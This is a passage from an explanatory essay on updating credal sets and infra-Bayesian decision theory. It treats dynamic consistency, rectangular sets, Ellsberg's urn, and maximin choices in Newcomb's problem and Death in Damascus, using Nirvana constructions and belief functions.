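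After an update, the agent usually no longer holds a credal set, and it can make choices that no credal set would explain. Kosoy's example is betting. If utility is linear in money and an agent with a plain credal set is offered a single bet, it is always optimal to stake either as much as possible or nothing. Constants can make a partial stake optimal. Suppose the constants are 0.5 in COPY and 0 in REVERSE HEADS, nothing else is at stake, and someone offers an even-odds bet that the environment is REVERSE HEADS. A stake of 0.25 brings both values to 0.25, and any other stake puts one of them below 0.25.

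### Changing the set instead of the update

Economists had already proposed several other ways to update a credal set. Gilboa and Marinacci describe two that ignore the agent's plan. Full Bayesian updating, the separate updating that failed above, gives as much weight to distributions that predicted the observation poorly as to those that predicted it well. Maximum-likelihood updating keeps only the distributions that gave the observation the highest probability.

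An agent that updates by maximum likelihood would keep only environment A after seeing the warning light and would press green, as planned. But it would have dropped B entirely even if B had given the light a probability of 0.49. The rule doesn't help in the coin example, because COPY and REVERSE HEADS gave heads the same probability.

Epstein and Schneider (2002), in *Recursive Multiple-Priors*, keep full Bayesian updating but restrict the set of distributions. They call a set *rectangular* if it contains every distribution formed by taking one member's probabilities for the next observation and, for each possible result, any member's probabilities for what follows, with a different member allowed for each result. They assume that at every point the agent's preferences satisfy versions of Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms and depend only on what can still happen. With some further conditions,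 they prove that such an agent is dynamically consistent if and only if its set is rectangular and it updates every member by Bayes' rule.

The set containing COPY and REVERSE HEADS isn't rectangular. Making it rectangular requires adding hybrids, such as an environment that behaves like REVERSE HEADS after heads and like COPY after tails, so that the worst case can be chosen separately for each side of the coin. With the larger set, the agent plans from the start to say "heads" after heads with probability 1/2, and it keeps to this plan after seeing the coin. Its guarantee falls from 0.625 with the original set to 0.5. The agent is consistent because its plan now includes the choice that separate updating would have led to.

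Epstein and Schneider show a similar drawback in Ellsberg's urn, which has 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow (blue or green in their version). Suppose the chooser considers every chance of black from 1/6 to 1/2 possible. She compares a bet on red or yellow with a bet on black or yellow, and she will learn whether the drawn ball is yellow before the final result. At the start, she prefers the bet on black or yellow because its chance of winning is known to be 2/3, while the chance for the bet on red or yellow could be as low as 1/2.

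If she hears that the ball isn't yellow, full Bayesian updating gives red a chance between 2/5 and 2/3, and black a chance between 1/3 and 3/5, so she now prefers the bet on red or yellow. If she hears that the ball is yellow, both bets win. So she knows in advance that she will never prefer her original choice after the message, and will sometimes want to abandon it. She would pay to avoid this free information, because if she is told about yellow and may switch, she effectively holds the bet on red or yellow. That bet guarantees only a 1/2 chance of winning, instead of the 2/3 guaranteed by her original bet.

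Replacing her original set with the smallest rectangular set that contains it removes this conflict but reverses her first choice. The bet on red or yellow still guarantees 1/2, but the guarantee for black or yellow falls to 4/9. In the larger set, the chance of red ranges from 1/5 to 5/9, although she knows that exactly a third of the balls are red. Epstein and Schneider accept that dynamic consistency can be problematic in such cases.

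Whether a set is rectangular also depends on the order in which information arrives. If someone were going to tell the chooser whether the ball was red, her original set would already be rectangular. An agent that relies on rectangularity therefore needs to know, when it builds its set, what kind of observation will come next.

Epstein and Schneider defend their approach for problems that are naturally described one step at a time. In one of their examples, a quantity moves up or down by 1 each period, and the chance of an upward move lies in a fixed range around 1/2. A modeller can choose any range for each step and make it depend on what has happened so far. These ranges determine a unique rectangular set, and the agent can compute its plan by working backwards from the end. Epstein and Schneider also distinguish the set of probability laws an agent considers possible from the set it uses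 to make choices. The second can be larger because it reflects the agent's backward reasoning as well as its information.

This works less well for a coin with a fixed but unknown bias between 0.4 and 0.6. If the agent puts no prior on the bias, the smallest rectangular set lets the bias change within that range before every flip, so the agent can no longer learn from past flips. Gilboa and Marinacci describe rectangularity in general as a kind of independence, in which the agent doesn't learn from present events which prior to trust next. A modeller can still have the range narrow as data accumulate, but must build that learning into the one-step ranges.

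Later work has extended the approach. In *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality*, Bastianello, Faro and Santos (2021) treat the credal set as a group of experts. The agent adds experts until it reaches the smallest rectangular set containing the original one. The added experts may hold combinations of views that nobody in the original group held. In *Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes*, Marinacci, Principi and Stanca (2023) study agents that compute the value of consumption over time recursively, from one period to the next. Under a standard monotonicity condition, such an agent's aversion to ambiguity can't change when the agent gains the same utility in every state. The maximin rule has this property, but the result rules out recursive versions of many other attitudes to uncertainty.

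### Letting the update depend on the plan

The infra-Bayesian update handles the urn without enlarging the set. If the chooser hears that the ball isn't yellow, the update gives each distribution a constant equal to its probability of yellow, because both bets would have won on yellow. This constant is 2/3 − p, where p is the distribution's chance of black. The bet on red or yellow is then worth 1/3 + 2/3 − p = 1 − p, which can be as low as 1/2. The bet on black or yellow is worth p + 2/3 − p = 2/3, so she keeps her original bet.

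Suppose instead that she had been comparing a bet on red alone with a bet on black alone. Yellow would have paid nothing, so the constants are 0. The lowest values are 1/3 for red and 1/6 for black, and she chooses red. In both cases she knows that the ball is red or black, yet she bets on black if yellow would have paid and on red if it wouldn't. Epstein and Schneider exclude such behaviour with their first axiom, under which only the remaining possibilities can affect her choice. A chooser with Ellsberg's usual preferences therefore has to give up the set that describes the urn, her plan, or her indifference to what would have happened if yellow had been drawn.

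Economists have also explored updates that depend on a plan. Epstein and Schneider discuss one by Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent. The agent starts with a reference model and considers all models within a set statistical distance of it. It finds its best plan and the worst model for that plan. After an observation, it resets the distance limit to the distance now separating that worst model from the reference model. The agent then still prefers its chosen plan to the alternatives, but its ranking of the alternatives may change.

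Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff proposed a more general approach, which Gilboa and Marinacci summarise. The agent applies Bayes' rule to only some of its priors, and which ones it selects can depend on the choice problem and on the plan it made before the observation. In the coin example, it could keep only the mixtures that give COPY a weight of at most 1/2. After heads, the lowest value is then 1/2 for "tails" and 0 for "heads", so an agent that can't randomise follows its plan.

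If the agent can randomise, this selection makes the planned q = 1/4 only tied for best, since every q from 0 to 1/2 has a worst-case value of 1/2. No other selection of mixtures makes q = 1/4 the only best choice, because the minimum over any such selection is a straight line in q on either side of 1/2 and so can't have a single peak at 1/4. The constants in the affine measures do produce a single peak there. An agent that uses selected priors would need to break the tie in favour of its plan.

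An agent can instead accept that it will be inconsistent and plan around that. Gilboa and Marinacci mention work by Marciano Siniscalchi on *consistent planning*, in which the agent predicts its later choices and picks the best plan it will actually carry out. If it knows that it will say "heads" after heads with probability 1/2, it still does best to say "tails" after tails, which guarantees it 0.5. It would give up as much as 0.125 in utility for a device that made it stick to q = 1/4, whereas the infra-Bayesian agent wouldn't need the device.

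### Whether the agent owes its earlier plan anything

A reader of Kosoy and Appel asked why the agent should care about its plan once it has seen the coin. Before seeing the coin, the agent thinks the choice between "heads" and "tails" matters, but afterward it is indifferent. The reader saw no reason to think the earlier view is right.

The reader strengthened the objection by changing REVERSE HEADS so that saying "heads" after heads earns 0.1 instead of 0. Always saying "tails" still guarantees 0.5, while matching the coin now guarantees 0.3, so "tails" remains the better plan without randomising. But after heads, saying "heads" earns at least 0.1, and saying "tails" may earn nothing. An agent that follows the plan must then take the option with the worse minimum from that point on, because of what would have happened after tails.

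Kosoy replied that the same question arises for Bayesians. Priors are subjective, so one could ask why Bayes' rule should relate a person's present beliefs to her earlier ones, and some philosophers think it needn't. Kosoy finds it more useful to ask what happens if an earlier agent can ensure that later ones act well by its standards. The earlier agent then needs dynamic consistency, which a Bayesian gets from Bayes' rule and an infra-Bayesian gets from the new update. Another reply was to ask what the reader would do in counterfactual mugging, a puzzle about paying for a benefit that would have come only if a coin had landed differently.

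The comparison with Bayesians is only partly convincing. In environments that don't predict the agent, a Bayesian who cares only about what can still happen will follow her original plan anyway, because outcomes that can no longer happen add the same constant to the expected utility of every option. She never has to choose between the plan and her present preferences. Because a maximin agent does, Bayesian consistency doesn't show that it should follow the plan.

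Kosoy's point about design is stronger. Standards for judging a learning algorithm, such as regret bounds, apply to the whole policy from the point of view of the prior, and so does the maximin guarantee. If a designer chooses a policy because it guarantees 0.625 and then lets the agent reconsider after heads, the agent will average only 0.5 in REVERSE HEADS. Epstein and Schneider add that without dynamic consistency, a theory needs a further account of how an agent chooses when its earlier and later preferences conflict. But these arguments don't give someone who has just seen heads, and who made no earlier plan, a reason to act as though she had made one.

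Kosoy accepts that an earlier agent sometimes has good reason to trust a later one's judgement over its own. The result of a computation might change an agent's beliefs about the outside world in a way the usual update rule doesn't describe. The agent still shouldn't be able to predict the direction of the change, since it would otherwise have changed its beliefs already. If the agent treats the results of its computations as observations, the usual rule applies again.

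Another reader doubted that strict consistency is worthwhile for an agent that has limited computing power and sometimes has to replace its whole model of the world. The usual argument for consistency is that an opponent could exploit an inconsistent agent by leading it back to where it started, slightly poorer. But an agent that has changed its model irreversibly may never return to a similar situation. The reader suggested requiring only that the agent not lose too much through inconsistency. Kosoy saw no need to weaken the requirement in the theory, since the infra-Bayesian update already meets it, but thought practical algorithms might use simpler updates.

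## Newcomb's problem with a plain set of environments

An agent that can keep to a plan still needs the right description of its environment before it makes one. In Newcomb's problem, the opaque box is already either full or empty when the agent chooses, so the obvious set has two members, FULL and EMPTY, with no weights on them. Taking only the opaque box is called one-boxing, and taking both boxes is called two-boxing. If utility is measured in dollars, the table looks like this:

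| Choice | FULL | EMPTY | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | 1,000,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Two-box | 1,001,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The maximin rule two-boxes. Randomising doesn't help, because an agent that one-boxes with probability p guarantees itself only 1,000 × (1 − p).

The agent two-boxes because of how we described the set of environments, not because it takes the minimum. The maximin rule compares the two choices only in EMPTY, but two-boxing pays $1,000 more in FULL as well. The best-case rule, the Hurwicz rule, minimax regret and expected utility under any prior on the two environments therefore all lead to two-boxing too. So does Bewley's unanimity rule, which could not rank the two slot machines. Replacing the two environments with a range of probabilities that the box is full makes no difference, because two-boxing is worth exactly $1,000 more at every probability.

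### What the two environments leave out

Describing the possible states badly can make a foolish choice look like the best one. In an example from the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a student deciding whether to study for an exam lists "will pass" and "won't pass" as the states.

| Choice | Will pass | Won't pass |
|---|---|---|
| Study | 1 | −8 |
| Don't study | 5 | −2 |

Not studying is better in both columns because it is more fun. But the student is 90% confident of passing if she studies and only 20% confident if she doesn't. With those probabilities, studying has an expected utility of 0.1 and not studying has one of −0.6. Her table is wrong because it treats the exam result as independent of whether she studies.

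Causal and evidential decision theorists disagree about whether FULL and EMPTY contain the same mistake. According to the textbook, both want the states in a table to be independent of the agent's options, but they define independence differently. Causal theorists require that the choice has no influence on the state, which is true of FULL and EMPTY. Evidential theorists require that the choice gives no information about the state, which is false if the predictor is good. If the agent is 95% confident that the prediction is correct, then on the evidential calculation one-boxing is worth 0.95 × 1,000,000 = 950,000 and two-boxing is worth 0.05 × 1,001,000 + 0.95 × 1,000 = 51,000.

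The textbook illustrates the causal side's reasoning with a friend who has seen inside the opaque box and wants the agent to do well. The friend will advise taking both boxes whether the opaque one is empty or full. The agent knows this without hearing from the friend, so it seems that it should take both. The evidential side points out that nearly all previous one-boxers left with a million and nearly all previous two-boxers with a thousand. Philosophers have argued about this for more than 50 years without reaching a consensus.

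A maximin agent will one-box only if the set of environments reflects the predictor's record. *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (2008) credits Richard Jeffrey with the standard way to include such a record when there is a single probability distribution. Jeffrey added a second table to the table of values. It lists the probability of each state for each act, which is where the predictor's accuracy is entered.

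Adding the predictor to the set of environments isn't enough to make one-boxing the maximin choice. Let MATCH be an environment in which the opaque box holds the million if the agent one-boxes and nothing if it two-boxes. This counts as an ordinary environment because the agent sees the contents only after it has acted. A reader of John Q's *Solving Newcomb's problem with (possibly non) expected utility theory* (2016) similarly observed that a perfect predictor is functionally equivalent to someone who moves the money after the decision. If we add MATCH to FULL and EMPTY, the lowest value is still 0 for one-boxing and 1,000 for two-boxing. MATCH gives the same result as FULL if the agent one-boxes and the same result as EMPTY if it two-boxes, so it is redundant, like the environment that copied the agent's action.

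The agent one-boxes only if we also remove EMPTY, the environment that allows the predictor to be wrong about a one-boxer every time. An agent that keeps EMPTY in its set ignores the predictor's record, the most useful thing it knows about the problem. If only MATCH remains, one-boxing is worth 1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth 1,000.

### A payoff that depends on the policy

Aryal and colleagues, who tested their agent on the slot machines described earlier, also tested it on Newcomb's problem, with smaller prizes and a predictor that makes mistakes.

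| Choice | Predicted to one-box | Predicted to two-box |
|---|---|---|
| One-box | 10 | 0 |
| Two-box | 11 | 1 |

The agent's policy is a probability p of one-boxing. The predictor reads p and has an accuracy α between 0.5 and 1. It predicts one-boxing with probability

p(2α − 1) + (1 − α).

The predictor predicts one-boxing with probability α if the agent always one-boxes, and with probability 1 − α if the agent always two-boxes. A predictor with α = 0.5 ignores the policy and guesses at random. A perfect predictor, with α = 1, predicts one-boxing as often as the agent one-boxes.

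To find the best policy, note that the opaque box adds 10 whenever the predictor predicts one-boxing, and that the transparent box adds 1 whenever the agent two-boxes. The expected reward is therefore

10 × [p(2α − 1) + (1 − α)] + (1 − p) = 11 − 10α + p(20α − 11).

The reward rises with p if 20α is above 11, so the agent should always one-box if α is above 0.55 and always two-box if it is below. At exactly 0.55, every policy earns 5.5. In general, if the opaque box may hold M and the transparent box holds T, the threshold is 1/2 + T/(2M). With the traditional prizes, the threshold is only 0.5005, so one-boxing is the better policy even if the predictor is barely better than a coin.

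Aryal and colleagues gave their agent a list of candidate policies spread over the range of p and had it calculate the value of each. The agent then drew an action from the best policy, and the program passed both the policy and the action to the environment. Averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent's rewards and its rate of one-boxing matched the calculated optimum across the range of accuracies.

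This result doesn't test the maximin rule. The agent was told the predictor's accuracy and all the payoffs, so its set contained only one probability distribution for each policy, and an agent maximising ordinary expected utility over the same policies would have behaved identically. The simulation does confirm that the program can evaluate a payoff that depends on the policy. Aryal and colleagues wrote that dependence into the model by hand, whereas infra-Bayesians usually obtain it from ordinary environments with the Nirvana construction, which rewards the agent enormously if it ever proves a prediction wrong.

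### One-boxing "for the correct reason"

Aryal and colleagues say their agent picks the optimal action "for the correct reason". An evidential agent would also one-box, but they argue that it misunderstands the causal structure of the problem and so can go wrong in similar problems.

Causal decision theorists would deny that there is a correct reason to one-box. They say one-boxers end up richer because the predictor offered them more money. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* compares one-boxers to business-class passengers, who are richer than other passengers, although buying a business-class ticket doesn't make anyone rich. On this view, a one-boxer who wins had a choice between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000 and took the smaller amount. The simulation can't resolve this objection, because it scores policies by their average reward when the predictor responds to them, and causal decision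 theorists reject that standard for someone whose boxes are already filled.

An evidential decision theorist could object that the agent does the same calculation as evidential decision theory. The agent's expected reward is 10α if it always one-boxes and 11 − 10α if it always two-boxes. Evidential decision theory compares the same two numbers, as the expected rewards conditional on one-boxing and on two-boxing. We therefore cannot tell from these numbers whether the agent understands the causal structure.

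The textbook's smoking example shows the difference more clearly. Suppose, as tobacco companies once suggested, that a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke, and that smoking is harmless. Smoking adds 1 to a person's utility and cancer subtracts 10. She thinks she has an 80% chance of cancer if she smokes and a 20% chance if she doesn't. On the evidential calculation, smoking is worth −7 and not smoking is worth −2, so she should not smoke, even though abstaining would not prevent cancer.

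Here a plain set of two environments, one with cancer and one without, gives the more sensible answer, which is to smoke, because smoking is better by 1 in each. Yet the table has the same form as the one for FULL and EMPTY. If a designer instead built the correlation into a payoff that depended on the policy, the agent would get −7 for smoking and −2 for not smoking, so it would give up smoking for no good reason.

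So whether the agent one-boxes for a good reason depends on how the designer decided which parts of the environment vary with the policy. A predictor that has examined the agent would have made a different prediction if the agent's policy were different, whereas the smoker's gene would be the same under any policy. This is a defensible way to separate the two cases, but the designer has to draw the distinction before the agent calculates anything.

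Aryal and colleagues have a stronger case when they say that evidential agents can misbehave. In the textbook's example, the predictor threatens to reveal the contents of the opaque box unless the agent pays 100,000 in advance. An evidential agent knows that it would two-box after seeing the contents, whatever they were, so it expects about 51,000 if it refuses. If it pays and then one-boxes, it expects 950,000 − 100,000 = 850,000, so it pays to avoid seeing the contents. An agent that can commit to a whole policy could refuse to pay and one-box whatever it saw. If the predictor responds to that policy with the same accuracy, the agent expects 950,000.

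### When the accuracy is unknown

The maximin rule matters once the agent doesn't know how accurate the predictor is. Philosophers interested in imprecise probabilities took up Newcomb's problem early. Isaac Levi's *Newcomb's many problems* (1978), which first appeared in 1975, cites his 1974 article "On Indeterminate Probabilities". The calculations below are separate from Levi's work and apply the maximin rule to the prizes that Aryal and colleagues used.

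Suppose the agent knows only that the predictor's accuracy is between l and u. One-boxing has its lowest value, 10l, when the predictor is least accurate, and two-boxing has its lowest value, 11 − 10u, when the predictor is most accurate. If the agent can't randomise, it one-boxes when 10l is above 11 − 10u, which is when the midpoint of the range, (l + u)/2, is above 0.55.

This seems reasonable. A Bayesian with a uniform prior over the same range would also one-box exactly when the midpoint was above 0.55, because her expected utilities depend only on the average accuracy. If the maximin agent can randomise, its choice changes in some cases.

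| Range of accuracy | Lowest value of one-boxing | Lowest value of two-boxing | Choice without randomising | Choice with randomising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 to 0.58 | 5.0 | 5.2 | Two-box | One-box half the time (5.5) |
| 0.54 to 1 | 5.4 | 1.0 | One-box | One-box half the time (5.5) |
| 0.60 to 0.90 | 6.0 | 2.0 | One-box | One-box always (6.0) |

To see where the half comes from, rewrite the expected reward as

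5.5 + (2p − 1)(10α − 5.5).

At p = 1/2, the second term is zero and the agent gets 5.5 whatever the accuracy is. The agent gets less than 5.5 if p is above 1/2 and the accuracy is below 0.55, or if p is below 1/2 and the accuracy is above 0.55. So if the range extends to both sides of 0.55, however far, one-boxing exactly half the time is the only policy that guarantees 5.5.

The policy works because a fair coin makes the predictor's skill irrelevant. A good predictor fills the opaque box half the time because the agent one-boxes half the time, and a bad one does so because it is guessing. The agent then collects an average of 5 from the opaque box and 0.5 from the transparent one. The same kind of hedge let the tennis bettor ignore who had won.

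For a range from 0.54 to 1, though, the advice is very strange. One-boxing guarantees 5.4 and would earn 10 if the predictor were perfect, while tossing a coin earns 5.5 whatever the accuracy. By tossing the coin, the agent gives up as much as 4.5 when the predictor is good to gain at most 0.1 when it is nearly useless. One-boxing does worse than the coin only if the accuracy is between 0.54 and 0.55, a small part of the range. Under a uniform prior, one-boxing would earn 7.7 on average.

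The advice also changes abruptly. If the range starts at 0.56, the agent always one-boxes. If it starts at exactly 0.55, every policy with p of at least 1/2 guarantees 5.5, so the agent can choose any of them. If it starts at 0.549, the agent has to toss a coin. Few people could say whether the lowest accuracy they take seriously is 0.56 or 0.549.

The traditional prizes make the trade even worse. Suppose the agent assumes only that the predictor does at least as well as chance. One-boxing half the time then earns $500,500 on average, however accurate the predictor is. Always one-boxing earns at least $500,000 on average, and would earn $1,000,000 if the predictor were perfect. An agent following the maximin rule therefore gives up a possible $499,500 for an extra $500 in the worst case.

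The minimax regret rule avoids this. With the small prizes and a predictor accuracy between 0.54 and 1, the coin has a regret of 4.5 if the predictor is perfect, whereas always one-boxing has a regret of at most 0.2. An agent following the rule one-boxes with probability 45/46, or about 98% of the time, which lowers the largest regret slightly below 0.2. A designer who thinks this policy is obviously better than the coin has a reason to care about regret as well as the guaranteed reward.

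A maximin agent can also reach a sensible choice with a prior over several sets. Suppose it gives a small weight to the hypothesis that the accuracy is 0.9 and the rest to the range from 0.54 to 1. Switching from the coin to always one-boxing raises expected utility by 3.5 under the hypothesis and lowers the minimum over the range by 0.1. The agent therefore always one-boxes if the hypothesis has a weight above 0.1/3.6, or about 2.8%. Anyone who has watched the predictor succeed many times could justify that weight, so the coin toss is a serious recommendation only for an agent with no more evidence than the range itself.

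Someone with no evidence about the predictor might have to allow for accuracies below 1/2 as well. John Q argued that the chance of meeting a being like Newcomb's is tiny, and that any being who did offer such a choice would be just as likely to reward greed. In the model, a being that rewards greed is a predictor with low accuracy, because it tends to fill the box for two-boxers. If the possible accuracies are balanced around 1/2, a Bayesian two-boxes and expects 6. A maximin agent that allows every accuracy from 0 to 1 tosses the coin and expects 5.5. But an agent facing Newcomb's problem as usually stated has seen or heard of the predictor's successes, so it shouldn't assume that the accuracies are balanced around 1/2 or allow every accuracy from 0 to 1.

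### One accuracy or two

The hedge also relies on the predictor being equally accurate about one-boxers and two-boxers, which a good overall record doesn't guarantee. Suppose 90 of the last 100 players two-boxed and the predictor predicted two-boxing for all 100. It was right 90% of the time but wrong about all 10 one-boxers, who each found an empty box.

Let α₁ be the predictor's accuracy for agents that one-box and α₂ its accuracy for agents that two-box. For a policy that one-boxes with probability p, let the predictor predict one-boxing with probability pα₁ + (1 − p)(1 − α₂). The expected reward is then

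p × 10α₁ + (1 − p) × (11 − 10α₂).

If the agent knows both numbers, it one-boxes when their sum is more than 1.1. For the predictor with 90 correct forecasts out of 100, the sum is 0 + 1 = 1, so the agent should two-box despite the predictor's record.

If each accuracy could be anything from 0.54 to 1, whatever the other is, the worst case for every policy is α₁ = 0.54 and α₂ = 1. The agent's guarantee is then 5.4p + (1 − p), which is highest at p = 1, so the agent always one-boxes and is guaranteed 5.4. The coin now guarantees only 3.2. Using a larger set, which means the agent knows less about the predictor, therefore leads to the choice that most one-boxers would have wanted.

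The reason is the same as in the game where an opponent could see the agent's random draw. Tossing a coin protects the agent only if the predictor's accuracy is the same however the coin lands. A designer therefore has to ask whether the predictor has a single unknown accuracy, as it might if the uncertainty were about the quality of a brain scan, or whether it predicts some kinds of player more accurately than others. Under the maximin rule, the agent one-boxes half the time in the first case and always one-boxes in the second, even though the range of accuracy is the same in both.

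### How the predictor treats a coin

Some versions of the puzzle effectively forbid randomising. Another reader of John Q's post recalled versions in which the opaque box is empty if the predictor believes the player is deliberately randomising. An agent that randomises then gets only the transparent box's contents, and only when it two-boxes, so its expected reward is 1 − p. Always two-boxing is better, because it guarantees at least 1 even against a perfect predictor. The agent therefore never randomises, and it one-boxes if the midpoint of the range is above 0.55, as it is for the range from 0.54 to 1.

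A much weaker penalty can have the same effect. Suppose the predictor detects randomising with probability d and leaves the box empty when it does. For the range from 0.54 to 1, the coin's guarantee falls from 5.5 to 5.5 − 5d, while one-boxing still guarantees 5.4. The agent gives up the coin as soon as d is above 0.02, because the coin's advantage was only 0.1 without detection.

With some other predictors, the agent does better by randomising. Suppose the predictor works out which action is more likely under the agent's policy, and predicts that action with probability α. An agent that one-boxes 51% of the time finds the opaque box full with probability α, just as if it always one-boxed, and it also collects the transparent box 49% of the time. Its expected reward is 10α + 0.49, which is 0.49 more than it would get by always one-boxing, whatever the value of α. It could do slightly better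 by moving p closer to 1/2.

Readers of John Q's post also argued that a perfect predictor is impossible because a player could base the choice on something random, such as whether a photon passes through a filter. The formula used by Aryal and colleagues avoids this objection, because their predictor needs to know only the probability of one-boxing, not the result of the draw. Foreseeing the result wouldn't change the average reward in their game, as long as the predictor was equally accurate for both results. The transparent box adds 1 whether or not the opaque one is full, so the average depends only on how often the opaque box is full and how often the agent two-boxes.

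### Death in Damascus

In other predictor problems, it matters a lot whether the predictor can foresee the draw. In Death in Damascus, which the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper discussed in 1978, a man learns that Death will come for him tomorrow. He can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and he survives only if Death goes to the other city. Death has already chosen a city by predicting where the man will be.

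The puzzle is awkward for causal decision theory because the theory's advice changes each time the man makes up his mind. If he decides to stay, his decision is evidence that Death will be in Damascus, so Aleppo looks better. If he then decides to flee, Damascus looks better for the same reason. This doesn't happen in Newcomb's problem, because two-boxing is $1,000 better whatever the agent believes about the prediction.

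With a plain set of two environments, one for each city Death might visit, staying and fleeing both have a lowest value of 0. Tossing a coin guarantees a 1/2 chance of survival, provided that Death can't foresee how it lands. Now suppose Death reads the man's policy in the same way as the predictor above, with accuracy α, and makes his own draw independently of the man's. If the man stays with probability p, his chance of survival is

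1/2 − 2(2α − 1)(p − 1/2)².

He survives with probability 1 − α if he settles on either city and 1/2 if he tosses a fair coin. Aryal and colleagues report that their approach also behaves optimally in this problem, including a version in which the two cities aren't equally good. They also report that some such problems require a random policy.

Here the man has an ordinary reason to toss the coin, because no other policy gives him a better chance of survival at any accuracy above 1/2. But if Death can foresee the result of the toss as accurately as a deliberate choice, the man survives with probability 1 − α whatever he does.

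## Making the environments answer to the policy

The predictor in Newcomb's problem responds to the agent's policy, which an ordinary environment can't do. Aryal and colleagues wrote that dependence into the payoffs by hand, but Kosoy and Appel expressed it using only ordinary environments. They add an imaginary outcome, Nirvana, which gives the agent a very high reward if its action ever contradicts the prediction built into the environment. The agent doesn't expect to receive this reward, but the possibility changes which environment is worst for each policy.

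### One environment for each policy

A policy-dependent environment gives the probability of each next observation from the history, the agent's action and the agent's whole policy. The Nirvana construction turns it into a set of ordinary environments in three steps:

1. List every policy the agent could follow.
2. For each policy on the list, write an environment that always behaves as the original would if the agent followed that policy.
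3. Add a rule to each environment: if the agent takes an action that the built-in policy would not take, the next observation is Nirvana.

The results are ordinary environments, because checking for a contradiction takes only the history, the latest action and a policy that is already fixed. In Newcomb's problem there are two policies, so there are two environments:

| Choice | Built for one-boxing | Built for two-boxing | Lowest value |
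|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | $1,000,000 | Nirvana | $1,000,000 |
| Two-box | Nirvana | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The maximin rule now one-boxes. The table differs from the one for FULL and EMPTY only in the two cells where the prediction is wrong. A one-boxer in the environment with the empty box now goes to Nirvana instead of getting nothing, so Murphy, the imagined adversary, picks the environment where one-boxing was predicted.

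The list of policies has to be complete. If a designer left out the environment built for two-boxing, two-boxing would always lead to Nirvana, and the agent would two-box to get a reward that doesn't exist. Kosoy and Appel therefore require that Murphy can avoid Nirvana whatever the agent's policy.

The predictor doesn't have to be perfect. The built-in policy represents what the agent does, and a predictor inside the environment can still misread it. With the small prizes that Aryal and colleagues used and an accuracy of 0.9, one-boxing is worth 9 and two-boxing is worth 2 in the environment whose built-in policy matches the choice, and either is worth Nirvana in the other environment. If the accuracy is unknown, the set contains one environment for each combination of a policy and an accuracy. Nirvana keeps environments with mismatched policies from setting the minimum, which is then taken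 over the accuracies as before.

### How high the reward has to be

In Newcomb's problem, an agent following the rule one-boxes as long as Nirvana is worth more than $1,000. Other problems need a much larger reward, because the agent may have only a small chance of showing that the prediction was wrong.

Suppose utilities run from 0 to 1, and an agent can either take a sure 0.5 or play a game. If it plays, a predictor gives the agent 0.8 if it predicts that the agent would grant a certain request, and 0.3 if it predicts a refusal. The predictor makes the request 1% of the time, and granting it lowers the agent's utility by 0.1. An agent that plays and would grant the request gets 0.799 on average, so this is the best policy.

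In the environment built for an agent that would refuse, the same policy gets 0.3 in 99% of cases and Nirvana in the other 1%. If Nirvana is worth 1, the average is 0.307, below 0.5, so the maximin agent declines to play. The false prediction stops being the worst case only if Nirvana is worth at least 50.2. If the predictor made its request once in a million games, Nirvana would have to be worth about 500,000.

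An infinite reward rules out a false prediction however small the agent's chance of exposing it, as long as that chance isn't zero. Kosoy and Appel used this version in their 2020 posts because they wanted to cover as many predictor problems as possible. The other version gives the agent the highest possible reward, 1, at every step forever. It can't rule out false predictions that the agent is very unlikely to expose or could expose only in the distant future.

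Repetition makes up for much of this weakness. Suppose the agent plays the game 1,000 times, always willing to grant the request, and Nirvana gives it 1 in the current round and every later one. An early false prediction could now give the agent hundreds of rounds of Nirvana, so the worst environment predicts correctly until the last 124 rounds. The agent is then guaranteed an average of about 0.775 a round, close to 0.799 and well above the 0.5 for declining.

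The infinite version is more expressive but makes the mathematics awkward. If an observation rules out a history that could have ended in Nirvana, the constant in the affine measure would become infinite, so the agent has to discard such measures before it updates. To put a prior over several hypotheses, the agent has to remove Nirvana from each, mix them, and then put Nirvana back. Kosoy and Appel expected nearly all of these complications to disappear in the version with a reward of 1, which also fits more naturally with the theory of learning.

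### Why the agent can't toss its own coin

Kosoy and Appel allow only deterministic policies, which prescribe a definite action after every history. The infinite reward makes this restriction necessary. Suppose an agent could one-box with probability 0.999 and two-box otherwise. It would have a 0.1% chance of contradicting the environment built for one-boxing and a 99.9% chance of contradicting the one built for two-boxing. Its expected utility would be infinite in both, so it would prefer this policy to any deterministic one.

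A finite reward can cause the same trouble. If Nirvana were worth $2,000,000, an agent that one-boxed two thirds of the time would seem to guarantee itself more than $1,333,000. The incentive to randomise disappears if Nirvana is worth only as much as the million in the box, as it is when that prize is at the top of the utility scale.

Adding an environment for every randomised policy doesn't solve the problem, because no single action can contradict a prediction that gave it a positive probability. An environment built for an agent that one-boxes one time in a million would fill the opaque box equally rarely. An agent that always one-boxed would average $1 there and could never prove that environment wrong. Two-boxing guarantees at least $1,000, so maximin would again favour two-boxing.

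Kosoy and Appel also have a reason for this restriction that doesn't depend on Nirvana. Allowing randomised policies means assuming that the agent has a source of random bits that nothing else in the world can observe or affect. Kosoy and Appel instead model randomising as using a device in the environment. The agent deterministically chooses to consult the device, observes its output, and acts on it.

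The set of environments then has to reflect how good the agent's randomizing device is. A man fleeing Death may not have a coin to flip. A tiny robot may have room only for a fast, insecure generator whose output others can predict. A chip may produce too many zeros in a strong magnetic field, or give off heat when it produces certain numbers. An opponent may know the probabilities the agent has set but be unable to see the result.

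In Newcomb's problem, a device that one-boxes half the time gives the agent a third policy, which needs its own environment. The policy is worth $500,500 if the predictor fills the opaque box half the time for agents that use the device, and $500 if the predictor leaves the box empty for them. The agent one-boxes in either case, but it can't compare the options until it is told how the predictor treats the device.

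### Belief functions

Only two of the four cells in the Newcomb table affect the choice, so a *belief function* can leave out the other two. It assigns a set of affine measures to each policy, and the policy's value is the lowest value in its set. In Newcomb's problem, the set for one-boxing has a single member, the history in which the agent takes the opaque box and finds $1,000,000. The set for two-boxing contains only the history in which the agent takes both boxes and finds $1,000. Each measure has a scale of 1 and a constant of 0, and Nirvana isn't needed.

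Kosoy and Appel prefer belief functions to sets of environments partly because belief functions leave out environments that never affect a choice. The causal laws described earlier also leave these out. Unlike causal laws, belief functions use affine measures, so the agent can update without abandoning its plan.

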